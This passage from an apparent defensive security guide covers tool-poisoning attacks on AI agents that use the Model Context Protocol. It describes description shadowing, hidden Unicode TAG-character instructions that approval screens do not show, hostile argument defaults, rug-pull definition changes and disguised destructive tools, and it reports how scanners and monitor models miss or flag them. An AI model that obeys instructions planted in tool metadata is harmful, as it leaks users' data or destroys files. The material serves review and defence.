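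### The dispute over responsibility

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations before publishing. All five came back rejected, and the reasons differed.

When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's software kit received a report about tools that change after approval, they replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". This is reasonable, since a dishonest server could fail to announce a change. But it assumes that the host shows a call in enough detail for somebody to judge it.

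Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious server running on the user's own machine can already execute any code, so the kit does not try to contain it. By that reasoning, a harmful description adds little to the risk. The argument is weaker for a remote server, which cannot run code on the employee's computer and may be able to influence the company's other tools only through its tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their servers locally, but they note that the same text would reach the model from a remote server.

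LangChain rejected a report that its library didn't check tool descriptions, replying that the library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it: "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation." It also rejected a report that one of its functions silently skipped checks on the arguments of MCP tools, which it called intended behaviour. There is a good case for leaving descriptions alone, because a general-purpose library doesn't know which servers its user trusts and could break legitimate tools by altering or dropping their descriptions. The case for skipping argument checks is weaker, because a program can check arguments against a schema without judging anyone's intentions.

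Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, its agent framework, replying that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server and that "AutoGen explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted". Microsoft's documentation page *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.mcp._workbench* does warn developers to connect only to trusted servers, especially when the server runs commands on the local machine. The study measured AG2, a separate project that grew out of the same code as AutoGen.

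An example from Microsoft's incident response team shows how hard that warning is to follow. A finance department adds an outside server for checking invoices. The manager responsible for the service approves it, but nobody does a separate security review. A developer later changes the tool's description, and the agent starts sending unpaid invoices to the server. The department had followed AutoGen's rule in that it trusted the server. The team's advice is consistent with Microsoft's reply, because both leave the checking to the company that connects the server, but following it takes far more than an initial decision to trust somebody.

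deepset, the company behind Haystack, also regarded the problem as "trusted configuration behavior" and not as a vulnerability in its framework. It expects users to vet an outside MCP server as they would any other outside service. Unlike the others, it promised to make its documentation clearer.

Shaikh and Montaruli answer that Microsoft and deepset assume trust that often doesn't exist. People get servers from public packages and catalogues or from shared configuration files, and they cannot properly vet them. The protocol also has no marker that lets a model tell a description from an instruction. The model's own resistance is the only remaining defense, and it ranged from very good to poor in the study. No model provider guarantees that resistance by contract, and an update could change it without notice.

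Each reply makes sense for its own product, but together they leave most of the work to whoever assembles the agent. That could be a company with a security team or an individual who copied a configuration from a website. The individual can hardly check a description that the application doesn't display.

Adding a check to a framework would not be difficult, although the researchers' own simple scanner rejected fewer than half of the scenarios. They want the protocol to mark which text contains instructions, frameworks to scan descriptions and ask for approval of any changes, and companies to restrict which servers they connect. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also spreads the work widely, calling for clearer specifications, better coding practices and stronger validation tools.

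Two large directories have rules against this attack, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that no layer accepts responsibility. Anthropic rejects connectors whose descriptions interfere with how Claude calls other tools or contain hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins' tools, whether it appears in titles, annotations or anything else the model can read. A calculator plugin with directions for using the company's mail tool would be ineligible under OpenAI's rules.

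These rules apply only to servers in the directories, and enforcement may miss some violations. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Only some connectors get a closer review, in which people test each tool. If the office assistant's calculator came from a public package or a private web address, neither company would have checked it under these rules.

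### Protecting the office assistant

The most dependable protection is to keep the two tools in separate sessions. The calculator's description can affect `send_email` only if the model receives both, so the company could run arithmetic in a session that has no access to mail or files. This is less convenient, because the employee can no longer ask for the total and the email in one request. If the arithmetic session passes its answer back, the host should accept only a number, since free text could contain instructions.

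If the company needs both tools in one session, the approval prompt for `send_email` should show the full recipient list and the message. An assistant that runs unattended needs a fixed rule instead, such as a list of permitted addresses.

The reviewer can also test the assistant for this weakness. The test needs two mailboxes and a harmless copy of the calculator server whose description tries to divert messages from one mailbox to the other. The requests should involve email but no arithmetic, to show whether the description diverts messages even when the assistant doesn't call `add`. As in the Dynatrace study, the reviewer should check both the arguments of each call and the mailbox that received the message, and ignore what the model writes about its own caution. For comparison, the reviewer should also run the same requests with an ordinary description for `add`.

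Even a good result would not show whether the calculator company's real description is safe, so somebody still has to read the exact text the server sends to the model.

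## Reviewing what the model will actually read

An approval screen may shorten a tool's description, omit some fields or fail to display some characters. A reviewer should therefore read the definition itself and use the screen only for comparison.

### The review procedure

The reviewer can work through these steps for each server before anyone approves it.

1. Get the exact text that the model will receive.
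2. Print it in a form that shows invisible characters.
3. Read every field, including the annotations and each argument's description, default value and permitted values.
4. Question any text that does more than explain the tool.
5. Compare the text with what the approval screen shows.
6. Save the text together with the decision and the reasons for it.

For the first step, the inventory already holds the definitions each server returned. The request the host sends to the model is better evidence, because the host may have renamed tools or added text. Li and Gao captured such requests with OpenAI's logging feature and describe each one as containing the host's standing instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far. If a host doesn't let the reviewer see its requests, the server's response is the best substitute.

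For the second step, many programs can print JSON with a code in place of every character outside ASCII. Python does this by default. If somebody had hidden the word "test" at the end of the calculator's description, the reviewer would see this:

```json
"description": "Add two numbers.\udb40\udc74\udb40\udc65\udb40\udc73\udb40\udc74"
```

An ordinary screen would show only "Add two numbers." A hex editor, which displays a file's raw bytes, also exposes hidden characters, as *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) points out.

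Many different characters can be hidden in text, so searching for one known type is not enough. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a data file. The paper warns that other programs may display some of them, so text that looks clean in one program may still contain hidden characters.

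Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as helping to form letters in several Indian scripts and building some emoji. A short English description of a calculator needs none of them, so if it contains any, the reviewer can refuse it until the provider explains them. A Hindi description may need them, so its reviewer has to be able to read Hindi.

The third step matters because a reviewer who reads only a tool's main description will miss anything harmful in its arguments. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, a July 2026 study by Mohammadreza Rashidi, includes a tool called `verify_session`, described as checking the current session. The description of its only argument contains an instruction for the model to paste in the whole conversation, including any passwords or access keys. Another tool in the study runs software tests,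 and the default value of one argument switches off the sandbox meant to contain them.

In the fourth step, the reviewer asks what each sentence is for. The calculator's `add` needs two numbers, so a third argument that accepts free text needs an explanation. Any request for files or conversation history, any instruction to keep something from the user, and any mention of another provider's tool also need an explanation. Mentions of tools on the same server are common and usually harmless.

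The fifth step can turn up large differences. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients in November 2025 and found that five did not check tool definitions before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline included all the arguments when they asked for approval of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen data could sit out of view. Some applications have no approval screen to compare. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that NextChat ran tools without asking, while ChatMCP waited for the user to allow or cancel each call.

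### The approval-view gap

The host prepares the text on the approval screen and the text that reaches the model separately from the same tool definition, and MCP doesn't require them to match. Rashidi's study is about the most extreme difference between them, in which the screen shows none of the attacker's text.

The study focuses on Unicode's TAG characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F), which were meant to mark the language of a text, a use Unicode has since dropped. The range contains an invisible counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Mainstream fonts have no image for these characters, so a screen normally shows nothing, not even an empty box. The model still receives them, because text reaches it as numbers.

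Rashidi built a malicious server with eight attack techniques and connected it to a real MCP client. For each technique, he recorded whether the hostile text arrived in the data meant for the model, whether a simple keyword filter missed it, and whether it was absent from a simulated approval screen. The filter flagged only text that contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as a word for a password.

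| Where the attack was | What it tried to do | Keyword filter | Approval screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Make the model read a private key | Caught | Visible |
| Description | Add a hidden recipient to another tool's emails | Caught | Visible |
| Description, in TAG characters | Make the model leak data | Missed | Invisible |
| Argument description | Collect the conversation | Missed | Visible |
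| Default value | Switch off a sandbox | Missed | Visible |
| Tool name | Take calls meant for a built-in tool | Missed | Visible |
| Error message | Make the model run a downloaded program | Caught | Visible |
| Description, changed after approval | Make the model leak a password file | Caught | Visible |

All eight attacks reached the data meant for the model. The filter missed four, and only the TAG characters got past both the filter and the screen.

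Rashidi repeated the tests with three Python libraries for building servers and got identical results. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because two of the libraries belong to the same official software kit, the attack texts were the same each time, and a library that only passes text along is unlikely to change the result.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated screen removed invisible characters, so it was bound to hide the TAG text. Rashidi writes that he knows of no mainstream client that would reveal the characters, but the study did not test any product's approval screen. A company can check its own client by adding the word "test" in invisible characters to a tool on a test server and looking at what the approval screen shows.

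"Visible" in the table means only that a careful person could have seen the text. A host that shows only a tool's name would hide the argument descriptions and default values, even when they contain no special characters.

The study's main proposal is "byte-faithful" approval screens. A client would either visibly mark each character that the model receives but the screen cannot display, or refuse the definition until someone has cleaned it up. Web browsers already show an empty box for many characters they cannot draw. The study also proposes that an agent never accept a dangerous default value unless the user has confirmed that particular value. Its other proposals cover copied names and changes after approval.

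A byte-faithful screen would be cheap to build and would remove this particular trick. It wouldn't help an employee who clicks "allow" without reading.

### Whether models follow invisible text

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of agent frameworks, attacks hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 valid runs. This is compatible with Rashidi's results, because Shaikh and Montaruli measured whether models acted on the hidden text, while Rashidi measured whether it arrived and did not ask any model to act on it. Shaikh and Montaruli also defined this type of attack as using zero-width characters, which take up no space, or characters that control the direction of text, so their result provides little evidence about TAG characters.

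In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested zero-width and TAG characters on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model received a trivia question with a visible correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. Across 8,308 responses, a model's answer depended mainly on whether it had a tool for running code and whether its standing instructions mentioned the hidden text.

Without a code tool or an explanation of the hidden text, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. The models also differed in which characters they could read. Claude Opus 4 followed TAG text every time when it had the tool and a hint, while GPT-5.2 almost never did but followed zero-width text in about 70% of cases.

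These results make the 209 failures less surprising, because the trusted server in that study offered tools for files and web requests but none for running code. They also show that the risk is not zero. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions in TAG characters. The models in Graves's test are no longer current, and newer ones could be better or worse.

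A hostile provider could put the hint for decoding hidden text in the visible part of a description, but the reviewer could then see it, and the description of a legitimate calculator has no reason to include one. Unexplained hidden text is enough reason to reject a tool, even if the reviewer doesn't know how a particular model would react to it.

### Pattern scanners

A person can read every field of the office assistant's few tools, but a large registry may hold thousands. Many companies use scanners, which search definitions for suspicious patterns. Cisco's mcp-scanner, for example, comes with ten sets of rules for problems such as planted instructions and data theft. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), these rules examine tool descriptions and input schemas. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe another scanner, MCP-Scan, that also checks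 client settings and can check that trusted tools still match their approved versions.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to see how well this approach could work. It checked for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and commands followed by a tool name or web address. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

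| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commands | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| Length | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The check for commands made every detection. Removing the other two checks would have lost no detections in this test and reduced the false alarms from nine to six, although a different set of attacks might have triggered those checks.

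In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the hostile text was outside the description, for example in a tool's result. In others, it was worded as a policy, written in another language or contained invisible characters. Checking for invisible characters is an easy way to catch the last group. A rule that looks for English commands will always be unreliable at catching hostile instructions that don't sound like commands.

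Six of the nine harmless descriptions were flagged because they named a sibling tool, meaning another tool on the same server. One included the advice "Use read_text_file instead", which is useful but has the same form as description shadowing. A scanner that tracked which server supplied each tool could give low priority to mentions of sibling tools and high priority to mentions of another provider's tools. That might have removed most of the false alarms. Ignoring sibling tools completely would be unsafe, because a hostile server can offer two tools and use one to direct data to the other.

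Rashidi's keyword filter flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions, but that sample is too small to show that its false-alarm rate is lower than 9 out of 125. By the Wilson formula, 25 clean results are compatible with a rate as high as 13%, and Rashidi wrote those descriptions himself.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company scans 1,000 descriptions, 10 of them hostile, and Shaikh and Montaruli's rates apply. The scanner would flag 44.4% of the 10 hostile descriptions (about 4) and 7.2% of the 990 harmless ones (about 71).

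| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile | about 4 | about 6 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 71 | about 919 | 990 |

The scanner raises about 4 true alarms and about 71 false ones. Most are false because harmless descriptions far outnumber hostile ones, even though the scanner flags a much smaller share of the harmless ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the reviewer spends more than 12 hours finding four hostile descriptions, and six others remain among the tools that passed.

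A clean result is also weak evidence that a description is safe. A description has a 1% chance of being hostile before the scan and still has about a 0.6% chance after passing it.

This example is only an illustration. Shaikh and Montaruli measured detection per scenario, and counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions. The detection rate for single descriptions could differ. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since 9 false alarms out of 125 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 13%, or roughly 40 to 130 false alarms in this example.

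The assumed figure of 1% hostile descriptions may be too high for a public catalogue. Li and Gao's own scanner searched for phrases that tell a model to disregard earlier instructions and for labels meant to attract its attention. It flagged 18 of the roughly 31,000 servers from which it had extracted tools. Most of the 18 were demonstrations of attacks, and five contained instructions to use other tools, apparently written by developers who didn't realise the risk. The scanner must have missed some hostile servers, but if they are nearly this rare, false alarms will outnumber true ones by hundreds to one.

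In *MalTool* (2026), two authors independently read the code and descriptions of 200 real tools that a combination of scanners had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

Scanners are still useful for deciding what to read first. They become harmful when a company treats a clean scan as approval, or when reviewers see so many false alarms that they begin to dismiss every alarm.

### Review by a second model

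A language model can recognise suspicious requests even in forms that no rule anticipated. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, using a simulated company assistant with tools for mail, documents, calendars and system commands. Their hostile tool descriptions were subtle, such as a note that the mail tool automatically included relevant information about the user and the organisation "for verification purposes".

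A second model judged whether each call was safe, based on the user's request, the tool the first model had chosen and the tool's description. The researchers also tested signed descriptions, a set of fixed rules, and all three defences together. The table shows their results for descriptions that misrepresent what a tool should do.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Average delay |
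|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% | 4.83 s |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 8.2% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 12.9% | 5.47 s |
| Second model | 63.6% | 18.8% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% | 6.45 s |

The second model helped more than any other single defence, but it nearly tripled the share of harmless requests blocked. That share may be even higher, because another table in the same paper puts it at 28.2%. With all three defences, more than a quarter of the attacks still got through, and the assistant completed 78.4% of its legitimate tasks, down from 93.5%.

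Description shadowing was easier to stop than subtle misdescription. In a further test with more realistic wording, the combined defences blocked 78% of shadowing attacks and 71% of the others. These results are encouraging for the calculator example, but the researchers wrote all the hostile descriptions themselves.

These percentages don't show whether a second model is better than a pattern scanner, because the two studies used different attacks, and Jamshidi and colleagues measured decisions about tool calls, not about definitions awaiting approval. Their paper also describes using the second model to check descriptions before they reach the main model, which is closer to a review. For that use, an extra second of delay hardly matters, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of interrupting an employee's work.

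The second model also reads the hostile text, so the text may influence it too. It can also misclassify tools. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that the model-based part of Cisco's scanner labelled legitimate but powerful tools unsafe because it judged them by their descriptions and not their code. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that descriptions optimised by attackers to look harmless have passed model-based detectors.

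Jamshidi and colleagues recommend running the second model for a while without letting it block anything, to measure how often it flags normal use. A company could test it the same way on its own approved definitions. The model should give the human reviewer a list of sentences to check, with a reason for each, rather than a verdict.

### Deciding on the calculator

Suppose the calculator's definition passes review. The tool is described as adding two numbers, it takes two numeric arguments, and the printed text contains no hidden characters, surprising defaults or references to the mail tool. The reviewer can now be confident that this version of the definition contains no overt instruction to misuse `send_email`. None of the scanners could support a conclusion that strong, and reviewing a definition this short takes only a few minutes.

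A long description with plausible advice in every paragraph is harder to judge. Careful reviewers may disagree about whether a sentence such as "include relevant context" is helpful or malicious. A reviewer can ask the provider for a shorter version, or test whether the sentence changes how the assistant uses its other tools.

Reading a definition also can't show what the server will put in its results and error messages, or whether the code does what the text says. A reviewer may still miss a capability alias, for example by approving an openly described `tidy_workspace` without noticing that it gives the assistant a second way to delete files.

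## Finding one power behind several names

The company's approval rule for `delete_file` misses capability aliases such as the calculator server's `tidy_workspace`, which also deletes files. It would also miss a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes, including one that deletes files.

The company wanted to control deletion, but the rule as written only compares the name in each call with `delete_file`. Such rules are common. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes rules that allow a specified tool, deny it, or ask before each use.

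### Innocent, careless and deliberate aliases

Many aliases are innocent overlaps between a general tool and a specific one. University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code warns that the agent's file tools and shell reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. For example, according to a UT Austin lecture, a rule can stop the file-reading tool from opening a user's private login keys but not a shell command from printing them.

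Others come from *careless design*. A developer might describe `tidy_workspace` as organising a folder and forget to mention that it deletes duplicates. Shi and colleagues call such omissions undeclared side effects, and give the example of a file search that also opens the searched folder to every account on the machine. Developers may also assume that somebody else is checking. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because its author expects clients to control destructive calls. Of the 41 open-source hosts and developer kits examined in the paper, 32 had no approval step by default.

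In a *deliberate disguise*, the provider picks a harmless name because it expects companies to write rules about words like "delete".

The employee sees no prompt in any of these cases. The provider's intent matters when the reviewer decides whether to keep doing business with it, but the files are exposed unless the safeguard works against both honest mistakes and malice.

Adding more names to the rule still leaves many tools undetected. Yao and colleagues wrote a program to find destructive tools, meaning those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It looked for telltale verbs in tool names and also used the tools' descriptions, safety hints and confirmation code. To check it, the researchers had two language models list every tool in 40 code repositories. The program had flagged 54 of the 319 destructive tools (17%), far more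 than a rule containing one exact name will catch. It had failed to find 131 at all, often because developers had registered them in unusual ways, and had found the other 134 without recognising them as destructive.

### Building the effects table

A reviewer can find aliases by recording what each tool does and ignoring what it is called.

1. Choose a short list of effects. Read, write, delete, send out, execute and spend are enough for most office work.
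2. Read each tool's code, including any helper functions it calls, and note every effect.
3. Check which accounts, access tokens and folders the server can use.
4. Run the tool on dummy files and accounts in an isolated environment. Record which files change and which outside addresses it contacts.
5. Enter the results in a table with a row for each tool and a column for each effect.
6. Read down each column to find the tools that share an effect, then compare that group with the existing rules.

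The code is the best evidence of what a tool does, but the provider of a remote server rarely shows it. The server's credentials still limit what it can do through its account. If the account cannot delete files, the server cannot use it to delete them, whatever the code contains. A test run can reveal an effect but cannot rule one out, because the tool may behave differently with other files or on another day. If the credentials permit an effect that neither the code nor the tests show, the reviewer can mark it as possible and try to remove the permission.

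The company also needs to decide borderline cases in advance, such as whether moving a file to a recycle bin counts as deleting it. In Yao and colleagues' study, human reviewers disagreed with the models in five of 56 cases about whether a tool was destructive. In all five, the models called the tool destructive, while the reviewers thought its action was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

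A `confirm` argument in a tool's schema should not count as a safeguard, because the model can fill it in. Yao and colleagues tested this with planted text that instructed several low-cost models to delete a note. The server deleted a note only if the call included `confirm=true`. Even when the planted text did not mention the argument, the models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

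Suppose the office assistant has gained a few tools since the first review. The table leaves out `add`, which has none of the six effects.

| Tool | Read | Write | Delete | Send out | Execute | Spend | Rule for `delete_file` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | yes | | | | | | |
| `write_file` | | yes | yes | | | | Missed |
| `delete_file` | | | yes | | | | Asks |
| `tidy_workspace` | yes | | yes | | | | Missed |
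| `send_email` | | | | yes | | | |
| `fetch_page` | yes | | | yes | | | |
| `order_supplies` | | | | yes | | yes | |
| `run_command` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | possible | Missed |

Four tools can delete, but the rule covers only one of them. `write_file` is among the four because overwriting a file deletes its previous contents. `run_command` can do nearly everything, and can also spend money if there are payment credentials on the machine.

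The "send out" column shows that a rule for `send_email` would have the same weakness. `fetch_page`, which looks like a tool for reading, can also send out company data in the web addresses it requests from outside servers.

### Attaching permissions to effects

The company can now write its rules about effects and the things they affect:

| Effect | Resource | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The assistant's temporary folder | Allow |
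| Delete | Any other file | Ask a person |
| Send out | Company addresses | Allow |
| Send out | Any other address | Ask a person |
| Execute | Any command | Refuse |
| Spend | Any amount | Ask a person |

The host or gateway still receives only a tool name and arguments, so it has to look up the tool's row in the effects table and apply every matching rule. It should treat a tool with no row as having all six effects until somebody reviews it. It also has to identify the resource, which is easy for `delete_file` if the call contains a file path. A call to `tidy_workspace` might contain no path, and the gateway then has to treat the call as one that could delete any file the tool can access.

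Taking a power away from a tool is more reliable than asking about it. If the company runs the calculator server under an account with no access to employees' files, `tidy_workspace` cannot delete those files, whatever it is called. The assistant loses little, because it can still delete files with `delete_file`.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tests permissions of this kind on a coding agent. Its system, CapScope, defines each permission as an effect (read, write or execute) and a scope, such as one folder or a list of allowed commands. A separate model call proposes the permissions from the user's request and the project's file names. The host checks and locks them before the agent reads any file contents, so text planted in a file cannot expand them. When the main agent delegates work, each helper receives only the permissions it needs for its part. For example,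 a helper that runs tests may have no permission to edit source code.

The researchers hid instructions in five kinds of places and gave the agent five repair tasks. The planted action took place in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three alternatives, which either left the tools unrestricted or applied one policy to the whole task. The agent completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the alternatives, so the restrictions had little effect on how many repairs it completed in these tasks. Some of the benefit must come from dividing permissions among helpers, and the office assistant would not get that part because it is a single agent.

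Commands were still a weak point, because an approved test command can run any code in the project and search commands could read files outside the permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues therefore also recommend a sandbox. For the office assistant, removing `run_command` is simpler.

### Why a tool's own labels are not enough

Filling in the table takes work, and MCP seems to offer a shortcut. A provider can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, with cautious defaults for any it leaves out:

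| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | true |

The Model Context Protocol project's current draft keeps the specification's rule against trusting these hints unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the official C# software kit, more directly tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Each client has to decide which servers it trusts.

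The hints are least reliable where they would save the most effort. If a host skips the approval prompt for tools marked read-only, a dishonest provider can mark `tidy_workspace` as read-only to avoid the prompt. It is safer for the host to accept an unknown provider's label when it marks a tool as destructive, because the host then just asks for approval first.

Honest providers don't supply the hints consistently either. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tool definitions from remote servers in the official registry. Of these, 74% had at least one hint, but one publisher had supplied 45% of the collection and set all four hints on every tool. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were marked as destructive. In Afsar's random sample of locally run servers, 58.8% of tools had no hints.

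Hosts could make better use of the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and estimated that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval under default settings. If every application asked before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that figure would fall to 5.4%. But employees would see many more prompts. Among tools the researchers' program had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

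The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labelled as safe. The estimate also leaves out the many destructive tools that the program failed to flag. With those included, the figure across all 41 hosts and kits would be at least 10.6%. Both figures hold only if servers are honest. A provider trying to avoid the prompt would add the label, so the company still needs its own effects table for any provider it has no reason to trust.

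### Powers that are dangerous together

Some effects are more dangerous in combination than alone. The Model Context Protocol project's post on annotations discusses what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile web page, follow its instructions to open a private file, and send the file's contents to an outsider. The post points out that this risk depends on all the tools in a session, because users combine tools from several servers.

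`read_file`, `fetch_page` and `send_email` give the office assistant the full combination. `read_file` and `fetch_page` alone are enough, since `fetch_page` both brings in outside text and sends out web addresses.

In October 2026, Dishant Desle published an analysis of the source code of 28 Python MCP servers. *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it covered 1,384 tools. Desle counted 239 "sources", which bring in outside content, and 384 "sinks", which take actions with real consequences. Fifty-nine tools were both, and 14 servers offered both sources and sinks. Three servers contributed no tools to the count because they register them in non-standard ways, so the 14 are out of the 25 servers that the analysis could read.

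These figures show that the combination is common, but they only roughly indicate how many tools are dangerous. Desle sorted the tools by their names and arguments. According to Blanco's account, a tool named `search` counts as a source and a tool with a `query` argument counts as a sink, so an ordinary web search could be among the 59. `tidy_workspace` would count as neither unless its arguments marked it as one. Desle also analyzed each server separately, so the figures would not include a combination like the office assistant's, where the tools may come from different providers.

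### Permissions that can only shrink

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Suppose an assistant reads a salary file, fetches industry pay figures from the web, summarises both, and emails the summary to an outside mailing list. The company permits each action separately, but together they send confidential salary information outside the company.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, propose attaching permissions to the data as well. Each piece of data carries a budget, which is the set of actions that may use it. When a tool combines several pieces, the result keeps only the actions that every input allows and that the tool is permitted to pass on:

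```text
B(result) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ ... ∩ B(input k)
```

The symbol ∩ means "what the sets have in common". In the salary example, the budgets might be:

| Data | Show to employee | Save in HR folder | Email outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | yes | yes | no |
| Web page | yes | yes | yes |
| Summary of both | yes | yes | no |

Before each action, a proxy between the agent and its servers checks the budgets of all the data behind the call. Here it would block the email but let the assistant show the summary. No matter how many tools handle the data, no step can add an action that is missing from even one original source's budget. A person can still approve an exception with a signed token, which the proxy accepts once, only for that request and that data. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) limits delegation in a similar way, giving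 a helper at most the permissions of the agent that calls it.

Budgets also help with aliases because they refer to operations, not tool names. If the budget for web pages excludes deleting files, text from a web page cannot trigger either `delete_file` or `tidy_workspace`, as long as the company has recorded that both tools delete files.

The proxy cannot detect which text influenced the model's next call, so it treats everything the model has read as a possible influence and applies the combined budget to whatever the model writes. After opening the salary file, the assistant could not email even a lunch invitation to an outside guest until it started a new task or someone approved an exception.

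Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, running each task three times per model with and without the proxy.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
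| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

These are large reductions, and the proxy added only 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call. The 0% for Qwen 3.5 comes from 168 runs. By the Wilson formula, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.2%, or up to 6.4% if the three runs of each task always agree. Most of the remaining failures involved planted instructions or routes through scripts and shell commands, where the proxy cannot follow the data.

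The small loss of usefulness in the table is probably optimistic for a real office. On a set of harder harmless tasks, the proxy wrongly blocked 45%, and clearing the accumulated budget between tasks brought this down to 20%. The results also depended heavily on the manifests, the files in which the operator records what each tool can do and where its data may go:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
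|---|---:|---:|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

With naive manifests, most attacks would succeed and half of the company's ordinary work would fail. The checklist recovered most of the protection, which is encouraging for a company without specialists.

A manifest contains much the same information as the effects table and can be wrong for the same reasons. If an operator copies the provider's description of `tidy_workspace` and the description omits deletion, the proxy has no basis for blocking it. Jiang and colleagues exclude tool servers that hide their effects from their guarantee, and recommend review and sandboxing for those. When a tool has no manifest, the proxy searches its name and description for suspicious keywords. This search found every sink in the researchers' collection but also raised many false alarms,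 and anyone disguising a tool will avoid those keywords. Somebody therefore still has to read the code of `tidy_workspace`, or run it under an account that has nothing to delete.

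## Catching a definition that changes after approval

The reviewer approved the calculator because its definition was short and contained nothing suspicious. If the calculator company adds directions for `send_email` to that definition the next day, the office assistant's model will read them when the host next loads the list. The company can carry out this kind of rug pull without changing the tool's code.

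The attack works because approval usually attaches to the tool's name. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* observes that MCP ties a user's consent to the name alone, so a server can keep the name and change everything else. Microsoft (2026) calls the result "silent re-trust" because approval of the old text carries over to the new text.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined how current products handle such changes. The researchers' test server offered a `read_file` tool limited to one folder. Mid-session, the server removed the limit and added an argument for an outside web address, but kept the tool's name and description. The researchers ran four products against test servers like this one and studied the code or documentation of four others. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asked the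 user to approve the tool again.

### Cached lists and change notices

The July 2026 version of MCP helps clients keep their tool lists up to date in three ways:

- Each list carries a time limit, `ttlMs`, which tells the client how many milliseconds it may reuse the list before fetching it again.
- Servers should return tools in the same order each time, as long as the tools haven't changed.
- A server that supports change notices should send one when its list changes, if the client has subscribed to them.

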